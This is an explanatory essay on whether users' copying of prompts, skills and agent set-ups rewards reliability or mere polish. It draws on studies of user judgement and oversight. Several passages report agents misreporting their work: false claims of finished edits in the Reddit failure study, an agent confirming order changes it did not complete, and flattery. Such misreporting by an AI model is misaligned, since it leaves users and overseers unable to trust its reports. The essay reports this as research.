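# What community selection of prompts and agent scaffolds rewards

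## How prompts and agent set-ups spread, and what selection means

Community selection of AI set-ups happens when users copy prompts, instruction files and programs from one another, and some of these set-ups gain many users while others gain almost none. Nobody directs the process, and users choose from what they have seen in posts, lists, marketplaces and rankings. Each choice adds to the counts that the next user sees. It is an open question whether the process rewards set-ups that work dependably or set-ups whose results look good at a glance, and these could turn out to be the same ones.

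### The parts of a set-up

A developer who maintains the website of a small online shop might see a video post in which someone gives an AI agent a spreadsheet of orders and gets back an attractive sales dashboard a minute later. She might then copy the one-line install command below the video.

An agent combines a language model with a program that developers call a scaffold or harness. The model has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text in answer to an input, called the prompt, which includes any instructions. Because the model only returns text, it needs the scaffold to open the spreadsheet or run code. The scaffold passes it files, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and stops when the work is done. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven scaffolds, which varied enormously. Mini-SWE-Agent has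 about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and plugins. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's results on SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real software issues, are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times its size, though the underlying models differ. Scaffold makers also copy one another. For example, OpenAI copied the vocabulary of Claude Code's hooks word for word in Codex.

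The install command fetches a skill, which is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, written mostly in plain language, and sometimes scripts and templates. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how a skill takes effect. When the agent starts, it adds the name and short description of every installed skill to the model's standing instructions. If the model selects a skill as relevant to the task, it reads the whole SKILL.md file, then any other files the task requires. The dashboard skill might specify a page layout and point to a script that draws the charts.

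The post also recommends adding a few lines to her context file, which sits in the code repository and gives the model instructions that apply to every task. The maintainers of AGENTS.md, a common format for such files, count more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. Their sample file covers, for example, how to install a package and which tests to run before committing a change. Prompts, skills, context files and scaffolds are all configurations, meaning anything a user adds around a model to shape its work. A taxonomy by Galster and colleagues, cited in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), lists eight kinds of configuration for coding agents alone.

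### What an adopter gets to see

The developer found her skill through a demonstration video of one output that somebody had chosen to post. The video did not show how many attempts came before, or whether the dashboard had subtracted refunds from the totals.

She might instead have gone to a curated list, or copied a folder from a repository she admired. Such copying is very common. In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found that 50.5% were exact copies of another file in the collection, though some may be duplicates that one owner keeps in several places. Someone choosing a skill in these ways sees who made the list, what the skill's author wrote about it, and how many stars GitHub users have given the repository. But the stars are for the whole repository,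 which can hold many skills. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) uses a copy of one marketplace's catalogue with 133,149 skills in 13,460 repositories, about ten to each.

Marketplaces display more numbers. skills.sh, a directory which the company Vercel runs, ranks skills by how often people install them. Each skill's page shows the source repository, the install count, the organisation behind it, the agents people use it with most and the results of security audits. Vercel says it cannot guarantee the quality of every skill. SkillsMP shows stars and ClawHub shows downloads, according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), so "popular" means different things on different sites. An install count also doesn't show whether a skill works. According to skills.sh's *Privacy* page, the installer sends the skill's identifier, the agent's name, an approximate time and a fingerprint for removing duplicates,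 but nothing from the session in which the agent uses the skill. An install therefore counts the same whether the user deletes the skill that afternoon or uses it every day. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* also describes attempts to game the ranking.

Agents now read these counts too. A skill for finding other skills, which Claude Marketplaces reposts, instructs the agent to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs and to be cautious about any with fewer than 100. This appears under the heading "Verify Quality Before Recommending", next to advice to check stars and the publisher's reputation.

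Some leaderboards rank models or whole agents by the share of test tasks they pass. Others rank them by preference votes, in which a user picks the better of two outputs, usually without testing either. Adopters see a rank and a score in both cases, but an average score doesn't show whether the agent passes the same tasks every time.

Developers of testing tools describe adoption in much the same way. *SkillTester* (2026) lists popularity, ranking, reputation and surface documentation as the usual grounds for choosing a skill, and *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) lists README claims, stars and downloads. These developers have some reason to stress the lack of testing, since their tools are meant to address it, but the information marketplaces display supports their account.

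### Reliability, impressiveness and marginal utility

Reliability is how consistently a configuration meets the task's requirements across repeated runs and varied tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as reproducible success across repeated executions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a more detailed definition borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with a reworded request or a broken tool, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. They keep all of this separate from the success rate. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64, one that succeeds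 six times in ten gets 0.04, and one that always fails gets a perfect 1. That measure may suit an engineer who needs to know what to expect, but somebody choosing a dashboard skill wants repeated success, which is the sense of reliability that matters for what selection rewards.

Agents can succeed at a task occasionally without succeeding reliably. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models twenty times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The agents conversed with a simulated user, and code then checked whether the right records had changed and no others. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs on average and passed all twenty runs on 47.5% of the tasks. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, and every time on 10.9%. In coding, *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that scores fell two-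 to threefold when all three runs had to pass instead of at least one.

The Opus figures also show why the definition includes varied tasks. If the model had the same independent 66.5% chance of passing each run of every task, it would have passed all twenty runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It passed all twenty on nearly half, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks it passes every time, while it passes others only sometimes or never. A viewer who sees a demonstration on a task the model always passes therefore learns little about how it does on the others.

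Visible impressiveness covers the qualities of an output that a viewer can judge without checking it, such as polish, length, structure and confidence. The dashboard with the wrong refund totals looks as impressive as the one with the right totals. Li and colleagues report that many of their failed runs ended cleanly, after valid changes to the records, so a user who saw only the closing message could easily have mistaken them for successes. Polish and reliability may still go together, since an author who takes care over one may take care over the other, but how often they do is an empirical question.

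Marginal utility is the change in success rate when a user adds a configuration and keeps the model, scaffold and tasks fixed. It differs from reliability. Suppose the developer's agent produces correct dashboards 90% of the time with the new skill. If it did so 90% of the time before, the skill has added nothing, and her satisfaction with the result is not evidence that the skill helped. SkillAudit, the tool that *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* introduces, measures the difference by running each task with and without the skill and scoring both runs by the same rubric. Its designers aim the tasks at abilities that the skill has and the bare agent lacks. This suits a test of the claims made for the skill, but it will tend to show a larger gain than a user would get in ordinary work. The gain also depends on the underlying model and scaffold.

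### What a posted success is worth

Suppose one dashboard skill succeeds on 60% of runs and another on 90%, and that runs are independent. Each skill's author runs it five times and posts a video of the best run. For a success rate p, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, and the chance of five successes is p⁵.

| | Succeeds 60% of the time | Succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
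| At least one success in five runs | 0.990 | 0.99999 |
| Five successes in five runs | 0.078 | 0.590 |

Both authors will almost certainly have a good video to post. If a viewer starts with even odds on which of the two skills she is looking at, seeing a good video should raise her estimate that it is the better one from 50% to only 50.3%. If the author had instead reported five successes out of five, she could raise it to 88%.

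A single run can be stronger evidence than the best of five. If the author had committed to posting one run whatever the result, a success would raise the viewer's confidence that the skill is the stronger one to 60%, because the weaker skill would have failed four times in ten. The value of a demonstration therefore depends heavily on whether its author would have published a failure, and videos seldom include that information.

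### The Price equation

Demonstrations only start the process. To describe how copying changes a whole population of users, we need to separate the effect of their choices from everything else that changes. George Price published an equation in evolutionary biology in the early 1970s that does this. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) sets out the derivation and quotes Price's view that the mathematics applied "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general".

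In words, the change in mean reliability is the covariance of adoption with reliability, divided by mean growth, plus a term for what changes when users copy a set-up into new conditions. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is the reliability of a set-up and z̄ is its mean over all users. The growth factor w is the number of users a set-up has afterwards for each one it had before, and w̄ is its mean. Δz is the change in a set-up's reliability between the earlier users and the later ones. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when faster-growing set-ups tend to be more reliable. E is an average over the original users.

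A set-up that starts with a share q of all users later has a share qw/w̄. If each set-up's reliability stays the same, mean reliability changes only because the shares change. That change is the sum of q(w/w̄ − 1)z over all set-ups, which equals Cov(w, z)/w̄. If the set-ups' own reliability also changes, the second term is the average of those changes, weighted by the new shares.

Suppose two set-ups, with reliability 0.9 and 0.6, start with 100 users each, so mean reliability is 0.75. A month later the more reliable one has 110 users and the other has 190, so the growth factors (w) are 1.1 and 1.9, with a mean of 1.5. The mean of w times reliability (z) is (1.1 × 0.9 + 1.9 × 0.6) / 2 = 1.065. Subtracting 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 leaves a covariance of −0.06, and dividing that by 1.5 gives a change in mean reliability of −0.04. Mean reliability has fallen from 0.75 to 0.71, though neither set-up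 changed. Averaging over all 300 users gives the same result, (110 × 0.9 + 190 × 0.6) / 300 = 0.71.

The copying term can outweigh the gain from users choosing the better set-up. If the growth is reversed, so that the better set-up reaches 190 users and the worse one 110, selection alone would raise the mean to 0.79. But if each of the hundred new copies, running with other models and on other files, has a success rate 0.15 lower than the original's, that lowers the mean by 15/300, or 0.05, to 0.74, which is below where it began.

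Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows that an overall trend can be misleading about what selection favors. He simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, each learning from five singers of the generation before, and tracked how complex their songs were. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but misremembered songs as slightly simpler. In the third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but simplified the songs even more as they learned them. Average complexity fell in almost the same way in all three versions, even though selection favored complex songs in the third.

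A new model can make every AI set-up more reliable at once, and that improvement belongs in the second term. Agents in general could therefore work better this year than last even if their users have not been choosing well.

Nowak and Highfield criticize the equation as the equivalent of a tautology that people mistake for a model. Frank replies that it is a tautology but a useful one, because, like any identity, it rewrites a known total in a form that shows something the total did not. The equation cannot forecast next month's adoption, because next month's covariance may differ. It also doesn't explain why the worse set-up grew faster, which might have been because of a better video, an earlier release or a famous publisher. But it accounts correctly for past change, and *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* already uses it to measure selection in shared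 knowledge.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Complaints about popular prompts and skills tend to run together three claims.

1. Popular set-ups do not help.
2. Popularity does not track reliability.
3. Popularity tracks appearance.

Running the same tasks with and without each popular set-up can test whether those set-ups help, but it reveals little about how well users choose among the available set-ups. For example, every skill for making dashboards might be slightly harmful and the most popular might do the least harm, in which case users have chosen as well as they could. Or popular skills might all help, but no more than obscure ones do.

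Estimating the covariance between popularity and reliability requires reliability measurements for set-ups with few users as well as many. Samples of skills often leave out part of this range. *From Anatomy to Smells* kept skills with at least ten weekly downloads and then only the top tenth by stars, which meant 8,000 stars or more. *Beyond Maliciousness* left out both the most popular listings and the unused ones. Those choices were reasonable for studying how people write skills and what security risks skills carry, but a reliability test on such a sample could miss a relation that holds across the full range. Popularity may also lead to reliability, because popular projects may attract people who fix their faults.

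The claim about appearance needs the most evidence. Supporting it requires comparing popular and unpopular set-ups on both appearance and reliability, and checking whether, among equally reliable set-ups, those with better-looking output have more users. It isn't enough to show that popularity fails to track reliability, because popularity might depend on a publisher's fame or on luck. Even evidence that popular set-ups produce better-looking output would fall short, because if polish and reliability go together, users who cared only about reliability would still end up with polished set-ups.

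### Why selection might work

It is reasonable to expect users to sort good set-ups from bad, because they use a set-up many times, unlike a one-time demonstration, and can drop it if it keeps failing. If every user abandons a set-up at its third failure within ten runs, the set-up with reliability 0.6 loses 83% of its users and the one with reliability 0.9 loses 7%. In the month when the worse set-up reached 190 users and the better one 110, this would leave about 32 users of the worse one and 102 of the better. Mean reliability among those who stay would be 0.83, well above the 0.75 at the start, so even this crude rule would more than reverse the drop in reliability that the videos caused. If the people who stay are also the ones who recommend set-ups, the next round of adopters gets better advice than the last.

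This depends partly on new adopters learning that earlier users abandoned a set-up. Install totals don't show that, so a newcomer to a marketplace would still see the worse set-up on top, with 190 installs to the other's 110. Weekly figures and word of mouth could correct this, but more slowly.

Users also have to notice the failures. *@skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the model does not match a request to a skill's description, the skill never loads and the user gets no sign of it, and that people forget which skills they have installed. Yin and colleagues offer a rival way of delivering skills, so they have an interest in the complaint, but it follows from how skills load. The developer would have looked for another skill the same day if hers had crashed, but wrong refund totals may go unnoticed until somebody checks them against the bank statement, and by then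 she may have recommended the skill to others.

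## Can users tell which help worked?

When the shop's developer recommends her dashboard skill, she implies that the dashboard is good and that the skill helped make it so. She may be wrong about either. The totals might be off without her noticing, or her agent might have got them right without the skill. Researchers have tested both kinds of judgement by asking people how good some help was and separately measuring its effect.

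### Two plans for every question

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people used an interface called Planorama to answer 300 multi-step questions by following plans that language models had written. The questions were either school math word problems or trivia that required a chain of facts, such as which country originated the sport that the Auckland Aces play. Each question came with two plans, and the researchers had told the models to vary the detail, the number of steps and the strategy. Each plan listed what to find and in what order, without giving any answers. The plans resembled the written part of a skill, except that a person carried them out.

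A participant read both plans and picked the one that seemed more likely to lead to a quick and correct answer, or called a tie. The interface then assigned one of the two at random and revealed its steps one at a time. Participants had a calculator for mathematics, a web search for trivia and three minutes per question. They earned course credit or a dollar per question, and the twelve best performers won another $50, so they had some reason to care which plan worked. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to answer a question by following a plan.

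The random assignment makes the test fair. If participants had followed the plans they liked, each plan would have gone mainly to people who found its approach natural, and there would have been no way to tell how those people would have done with the other plan.

### One score from accuracy and time

No participant could try both plans on the same question, because they would know the answer after the first attempt. The two plans therefore went to different people, and a plan could look good just because more capable people happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty.

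Here an item is a question combined with one of its plans. Each item has a difficulty β and each participant has a skill θ. The probability that the participant's first answer is correct is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where γ sets how sharply success on that item depends on skill. Suppose γ is 1, and the two plans for a question have difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5. A participant of average skill (θ = 0) succeeds 62% of the time with the easier plan and 38% with the harder one. A strong participant (θ = 1.5) succeeds 88% and 73% of the time. If the harder plan happened to go to strong participants and the easier plan to average ones, the raw success rates would be 73% and 62%, and the worse plan would seem better. The model avoids this mistake because it also has those people's results on other questions.

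In a second equation, the logarithm of the time taken rises with β and falls with θ. This equation applies only to correct answers, because a slow wrong answer may come from either confusion or determination. The same β, rescaled, has to fit both equations, so a plan gets a low β if people who follow it tend to be both right and quick. Both plans are for the same question, so the difference in β reflects the plans rather than the question, and the plan with the lower β counts as more helpful. Simple averages of accuracy and time led to the same conclusions.

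### Preferred plans and helpful plans

The plan that most participants preferred was the more helpful one only slightly more often than chance. Balepur and colleagues also had a GPT-4o agent carry out the plans, which is closer to choosing a skill for an agent, and people's preferences were no better at predicting which plan helped the agent more.

| | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred plan was also the more helpful to people | 52.0% | 55.7% |
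| Preferred plan was also the more helpful to the agent | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| Variation in preference that surface features explain | 12% | 14% |
| Variation in helpfulness that surface features explain | none | 5% |

Ties count as half, so guessing would score 50%. With about 150 questions in each subject, chance can move these agreement figures by about eight points either way, and none clearly beats guessing.

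Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement. Each plan had only about seven executions, so the label "helpful" must sometimes have gone to the wrong plan. If it went to the right one three times in four, people who chose the better plan 60% of the time would agree with the labels only 55% of the time. But another comparison in the study doesn't use the labels. Because the interface ignored people's picks, some participants got the plan they wanted and others got the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally accurate and equally fast. This also counts against the idea that people know what suits them personally, even if a majority vote doesn't reveal it.

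The surface features in the table are the number of steps, the words per step, the overlap with the question's wording, the variety of vocabulary and a readability score. They predict preference weakly and helpfulness hardly at all. People preferred shorter plans in both trivia and mathematics. Shorter plans did help more in trivia, but length made no difference to helpfulness in mathematics. Reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would, instead gave higher scores to plans with more steps.

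One pair of plans shows how a sensible reader can prefer the less helpful one. A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-point shots in each, and participants must find how many three-pointers she averages per game. One plan subtracts the season's points from free throws and two-pointers from the total before dividing by the number of games. The other first divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers, leaving 9 points, or three three-pointers. Both plans are valid, and most participants preferred the one using season totals, but only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer, compared with 100% for the other. Balepur and colleagues suspect that participants chose the method they already knew. They also examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that most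 failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, which is hard to foresee by reading the plan.

Participants made these choices before using either plan, much as people do when they pick a skill from its marketplace page or choose the better answer in a public vote on chatbots. People who recommend a skill have usually tried it, so one might expect them to judge better.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

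*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge AI help after using it. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects they maintained. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, were paid $150 an hour, and usually recorded their screens.

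The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). After the study, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Based on these averages, a developer doing a task that takes an hour without AI would expect to finish in 46 minutes, take 71, and afterwards believe it had taken 48. Working only from a description of the study, outside experts in economics forecast savings of 39%, and those in machine learning forecast 38%.

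These developers' forecasts correlated with actual durations at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. But the tool's effect is the difference between how long a task takes with AI and how long it takes without, and nobody gets to do the same task both ways.

The screen recordings suggest one reason for the error. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, which they could have mistaken for taking less time. Less effort could also be a good reason to use the tool. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that they got value from it. So continued use, though a better signal than an install, doesn't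 show that a tool does what its users believe it does.

METR's trial is limited evidence about configurations. It compared AI tools with no AI tools, not one skill with another, and it measured time. The developers were also experts on their own code, where an assistant has the least to add. People don't always overestimate how much AI helps, either. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with a trial of GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, on a small standard task. Developers with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated a speedup of about 35%. That estimate is within the trial's confidence interval of 21% to 89%, so they may not have been wrong.

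### The follow-up, and why it was harder

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They completed more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers it likely that AI sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but does not consider its figures a reliable measure of how much.

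More developers declined to take part because they had come to like working with AI and would have had to do half their work without it. A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably also put some off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

A few missing tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds the two jobs that AI helps with most, the trial measures a saving of 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) fills in the missing developers and tasks using deliberately generous assumptions and estimates a speed-up of about 20%.

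Besides the withholding, some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin flip meant they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and then could not say how long either task had taken.

The first trial may have had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping tasks out of the trial when they seemed too important or too daunting to attempt without AI. This could have made the measured slowdown too large. It could also explain part of the gap between the measured slowdown and what developers believed, if they answered the final question about all their work and not only the tasks in the trial.

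The newer figures do not show that developers have become better at judging how much the tools speed them up. A developer who said "about 20% faster" both times would have been badly wrong in early 2025 and perhaps right in early 2026, because the tools had improved.

### What satisfaction measures

Surveys cover many more people than trials, but their results depend a good deal on the questions. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, finds that studies of perceived productivity are the most favourable, while objective measurements include many more neutral and negative results. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers who had GitHub Copilot, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Both figures are self-reported, so the engineers evidently valued something other than time.

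A large saving in time can also be worth little. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, it asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. A researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in a fraction of the time it would take by hand, but gain much less than the time saved suggests if they would never have built it otherwise. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, but nobody has checked those estimates against the work.

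Activity logs don't establish whether users can tell which help worked either. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said AI coding tools had made them more productive. In the logs, AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 for other developers. This confirms that AI users produced more text, but not that the code was good.

People can be mistaken even about why they like a tool. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated reasons for wanting help with the choices they made. Participants ranked urgency first, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a message required had the strongest relation, with a correlation of about 0.6, but participants rated it only moderately important. The reasons users give when they recommend a tool may therefore be wrong.

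Self-assessment does work for some questions. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who had written code with an agent or a chatbot rated how well they understood it, then answered questions about it and extended it. Their ratings correlated with their results on both tasks. This may be because they could consult their understanding directly, whereas the developers in METR's trial had to imagine how long a task would have taken in other circumstances.

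### Checking finished work

Users should find it easier to judge whether an output is correct than what a tool contributed, since they can inspect the output. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent on six small Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the last two, it passed the checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

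Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they missed a defect, 79% of the time they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they had caught the defect (4.30 in the first round) or not (4.12). Time spent distinguished the two cases far better, at 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Participants also rated their own checking as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect, so they had some sense of when they had been careful.

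This weakens the argument that users will abandon set-ups that fail. In the earlier example, dropping a set-up at its third failure raised mean reliability from 0.71 to 0.83, but only because users noticed every failure. If all the failures are silent and users notice 39% of them, the worse set-up loses 20% of its users instead of 83%, and the better one loses less than 1%. Mean reliability then rises only to 0.73, which is below the 0.75 at which the example began. Many real failures are easier to see than these defects, so the effect for most set-ups should fall between these two cases.

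Showing people more of what an agent did doesn't ensure that they notice its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. In the first study, they asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had failed to find the child price and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

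In the second study, the researchers summarised finished runs in different ways and asked participants whether the result was correct. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, recognising wrong answers 39% of the time, compared with 65% for a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so this comparison is rough. The participants' written explanations are more informative. Many who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added that they would have gone about it in a similar way.

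The third study compared the standard trace with an improved display that added requirements, assumptions, highlights and links. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48 for each display. The effect on confidence was larger. With the old display, people who wrongly accepted a bad answer rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average, while those who rightly accepted a good one rated theirs at 5.05. With the new display, the ratings were 4.82 for wrong acceptances and 4.71 for right ones, so confidence no longer helped show who was right. The sample is too small for much certainty, but the likely cause is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met, including those it had not met.

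A pleasant exchange can mislead users in the same way as a row of ticks. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a simulated shop customer who asks an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck. The agent confirms that the changes are complete, the customer leaves satisfied, and human raters give the exchange 5.5 out of 7, although one pending order never changed. Twelve of the agent's thirteen actions were correct, and the incorrect one did not affect the raters' impressions.

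### What users report, and what they forget

Complaints about confidently wrong agents are common on the forums where people trade prompts and skills. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find those in which an agent had mishandled a task. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. About a tenth were false reports of work done, such as an agent claiming to have updated fifteen files when it had left one unchanged. Another 3.6% concerned unjustified confidence. These posts show that users catch some errors, but not how many they miss, and Mittal and colleagues do not use them to estimate how common each failure is.

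Researchers asked 73 experienced users of agents to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types on the researchers' list. When participants then read short descriptions of particular failures, every type had happened to at least one of them. Excessive flattery had happened to 13 of the 16 people who read about it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a type of failure was unrelated to how many had experienced it. So someone who writes a recommendation from memory, even in good faith, will leave out much of what went wrong.

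The same participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than did those who had only read about it, and were more willing to keep delegating. This could be sound judgement if they had found ways to cope, but it also means that the people with the most experience may give the mildest warnings.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to agents plan holidays, make slides and draw up a budget with two commercial products, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed and mostly got the simple tasks done, but they also had serious difficulties, including being expected to trust the agents without being given any reason to.

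### Whether months of use teach better judgement

Nearly all of this evidence comes from sessions of a few minutes or hours, or from tasks that the researchers chose. Someone who uses one set-up every day for months will see it succeed and fail on many tasks, and could learn its weaknesses better than any participant in Planorama had a chance to. This is a serious objection, and there is little evidence on it.

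In the METR trial, Becker and colleagues found that developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who did not, with no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. One developer with more than 50 hours worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the benefit might come only after long use. After publication, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours before the study began. Including that developer's tasks changes the estimated speedup from 25% to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to settle whether experience helps, and their results measure how well they used the tool rather than how well they could judge it.

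Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often used agents caught no more silent defects than people who seldom used them. Python beginners caught 17% and advanced Python programmers caught 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Long exposure may even reduce scrutiny. *Waypoint* (2026) cites evidence that as reviewers see more code changes from agents, they approve more of them and write fewer comments on particular lines. This could be complacency, but the agents may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which changes were safe.

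Experience seems to teach people precautions. Among Mittal and colleagues' participants, those who had experienced a failure were more likely than those who only imagined one to suggest writing clearer instructions or checking the work by hand. One had made a habit of reading every change before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary.

The clearest improvement in any of these studies came from finding out about hidden mistakes. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had actually performed. The share of silent defects participants caught then rose from 28% to 51%, although some of that could be practice, and their confidence hardly changed. An obvious failure had a shorter effect. People caught half of the silent defects that came directly after one, but only one in eleven when a correct task had come in between.

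Months of use will therefore help most where users can see how the work turned out. The shop's developer could check her dashboard against the bank statement each month and would soon learn about the refunds. She would then know how her own skill performs, but not whether another would have done better or whether she needed one at all.

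## Popular prompting tricks put to the test

Users can most easily test whether they need a configuration when it is one sentence long, because they can delete it and ask the same questions again. Many popular prompting tricks are that short. Since 2022, people have advised one another to tell a model to think step by step or act as an expert, to say please, to offer it a tip, and even to threaten it.

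Some of this advice spread through social media. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested tipping because someone had suggested in a post that models respond better when offered a tip. Prompt libraries also copy from one another. BoredHumans, one of the collections in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025), has 964 prompts from sources that include an earlier list, Awesome ChatGPT Prompts. Other prompts are sold on the marketplace PromptBase. According to *Prompting DALL·E for Fun and Profit*, sellers there upload a prompt for an image generator with a description, the model it is for and example images. The site runs the prompt to check its quality, but the buyer still sees images that the seller chose.

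*Selling in Prompt Marketplace* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied how a listing's language and demonstrations affect sales. No published study seems to have tested whether the prompts that sell work better than those that don't. The experiments on prompting tricks likewise test only popular advice, so they can't show whether it works better than advice that nobody shares.

### Tips, threats and rudeness

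Salinas and Morstatter added the promise of a tip to questions from 11 classification tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or answering a question about a passage. They tested ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Llama 2 7B (smallest) | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B (largest) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a tip | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
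| "I won't tip" | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $10 tip | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Offering a $10 tip raised the smallest model's score by more than ten points, but it didn't help ChatGPT and made the largest Llama do worse. The smallest model's gain may have had little to do with money, since turning the question into a command also raised its score, to 49.4%.

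The Generative AI Labs at the Wharton School, a business school in Philadelphia, have tested several popular tricks in their series Prompting Science Reports. According to the summary in the labs' *Research and Insights*, the researchers behind *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* found that neither offering a model a tip nor threatening it significantly improved its performance on difficult benchmarks.

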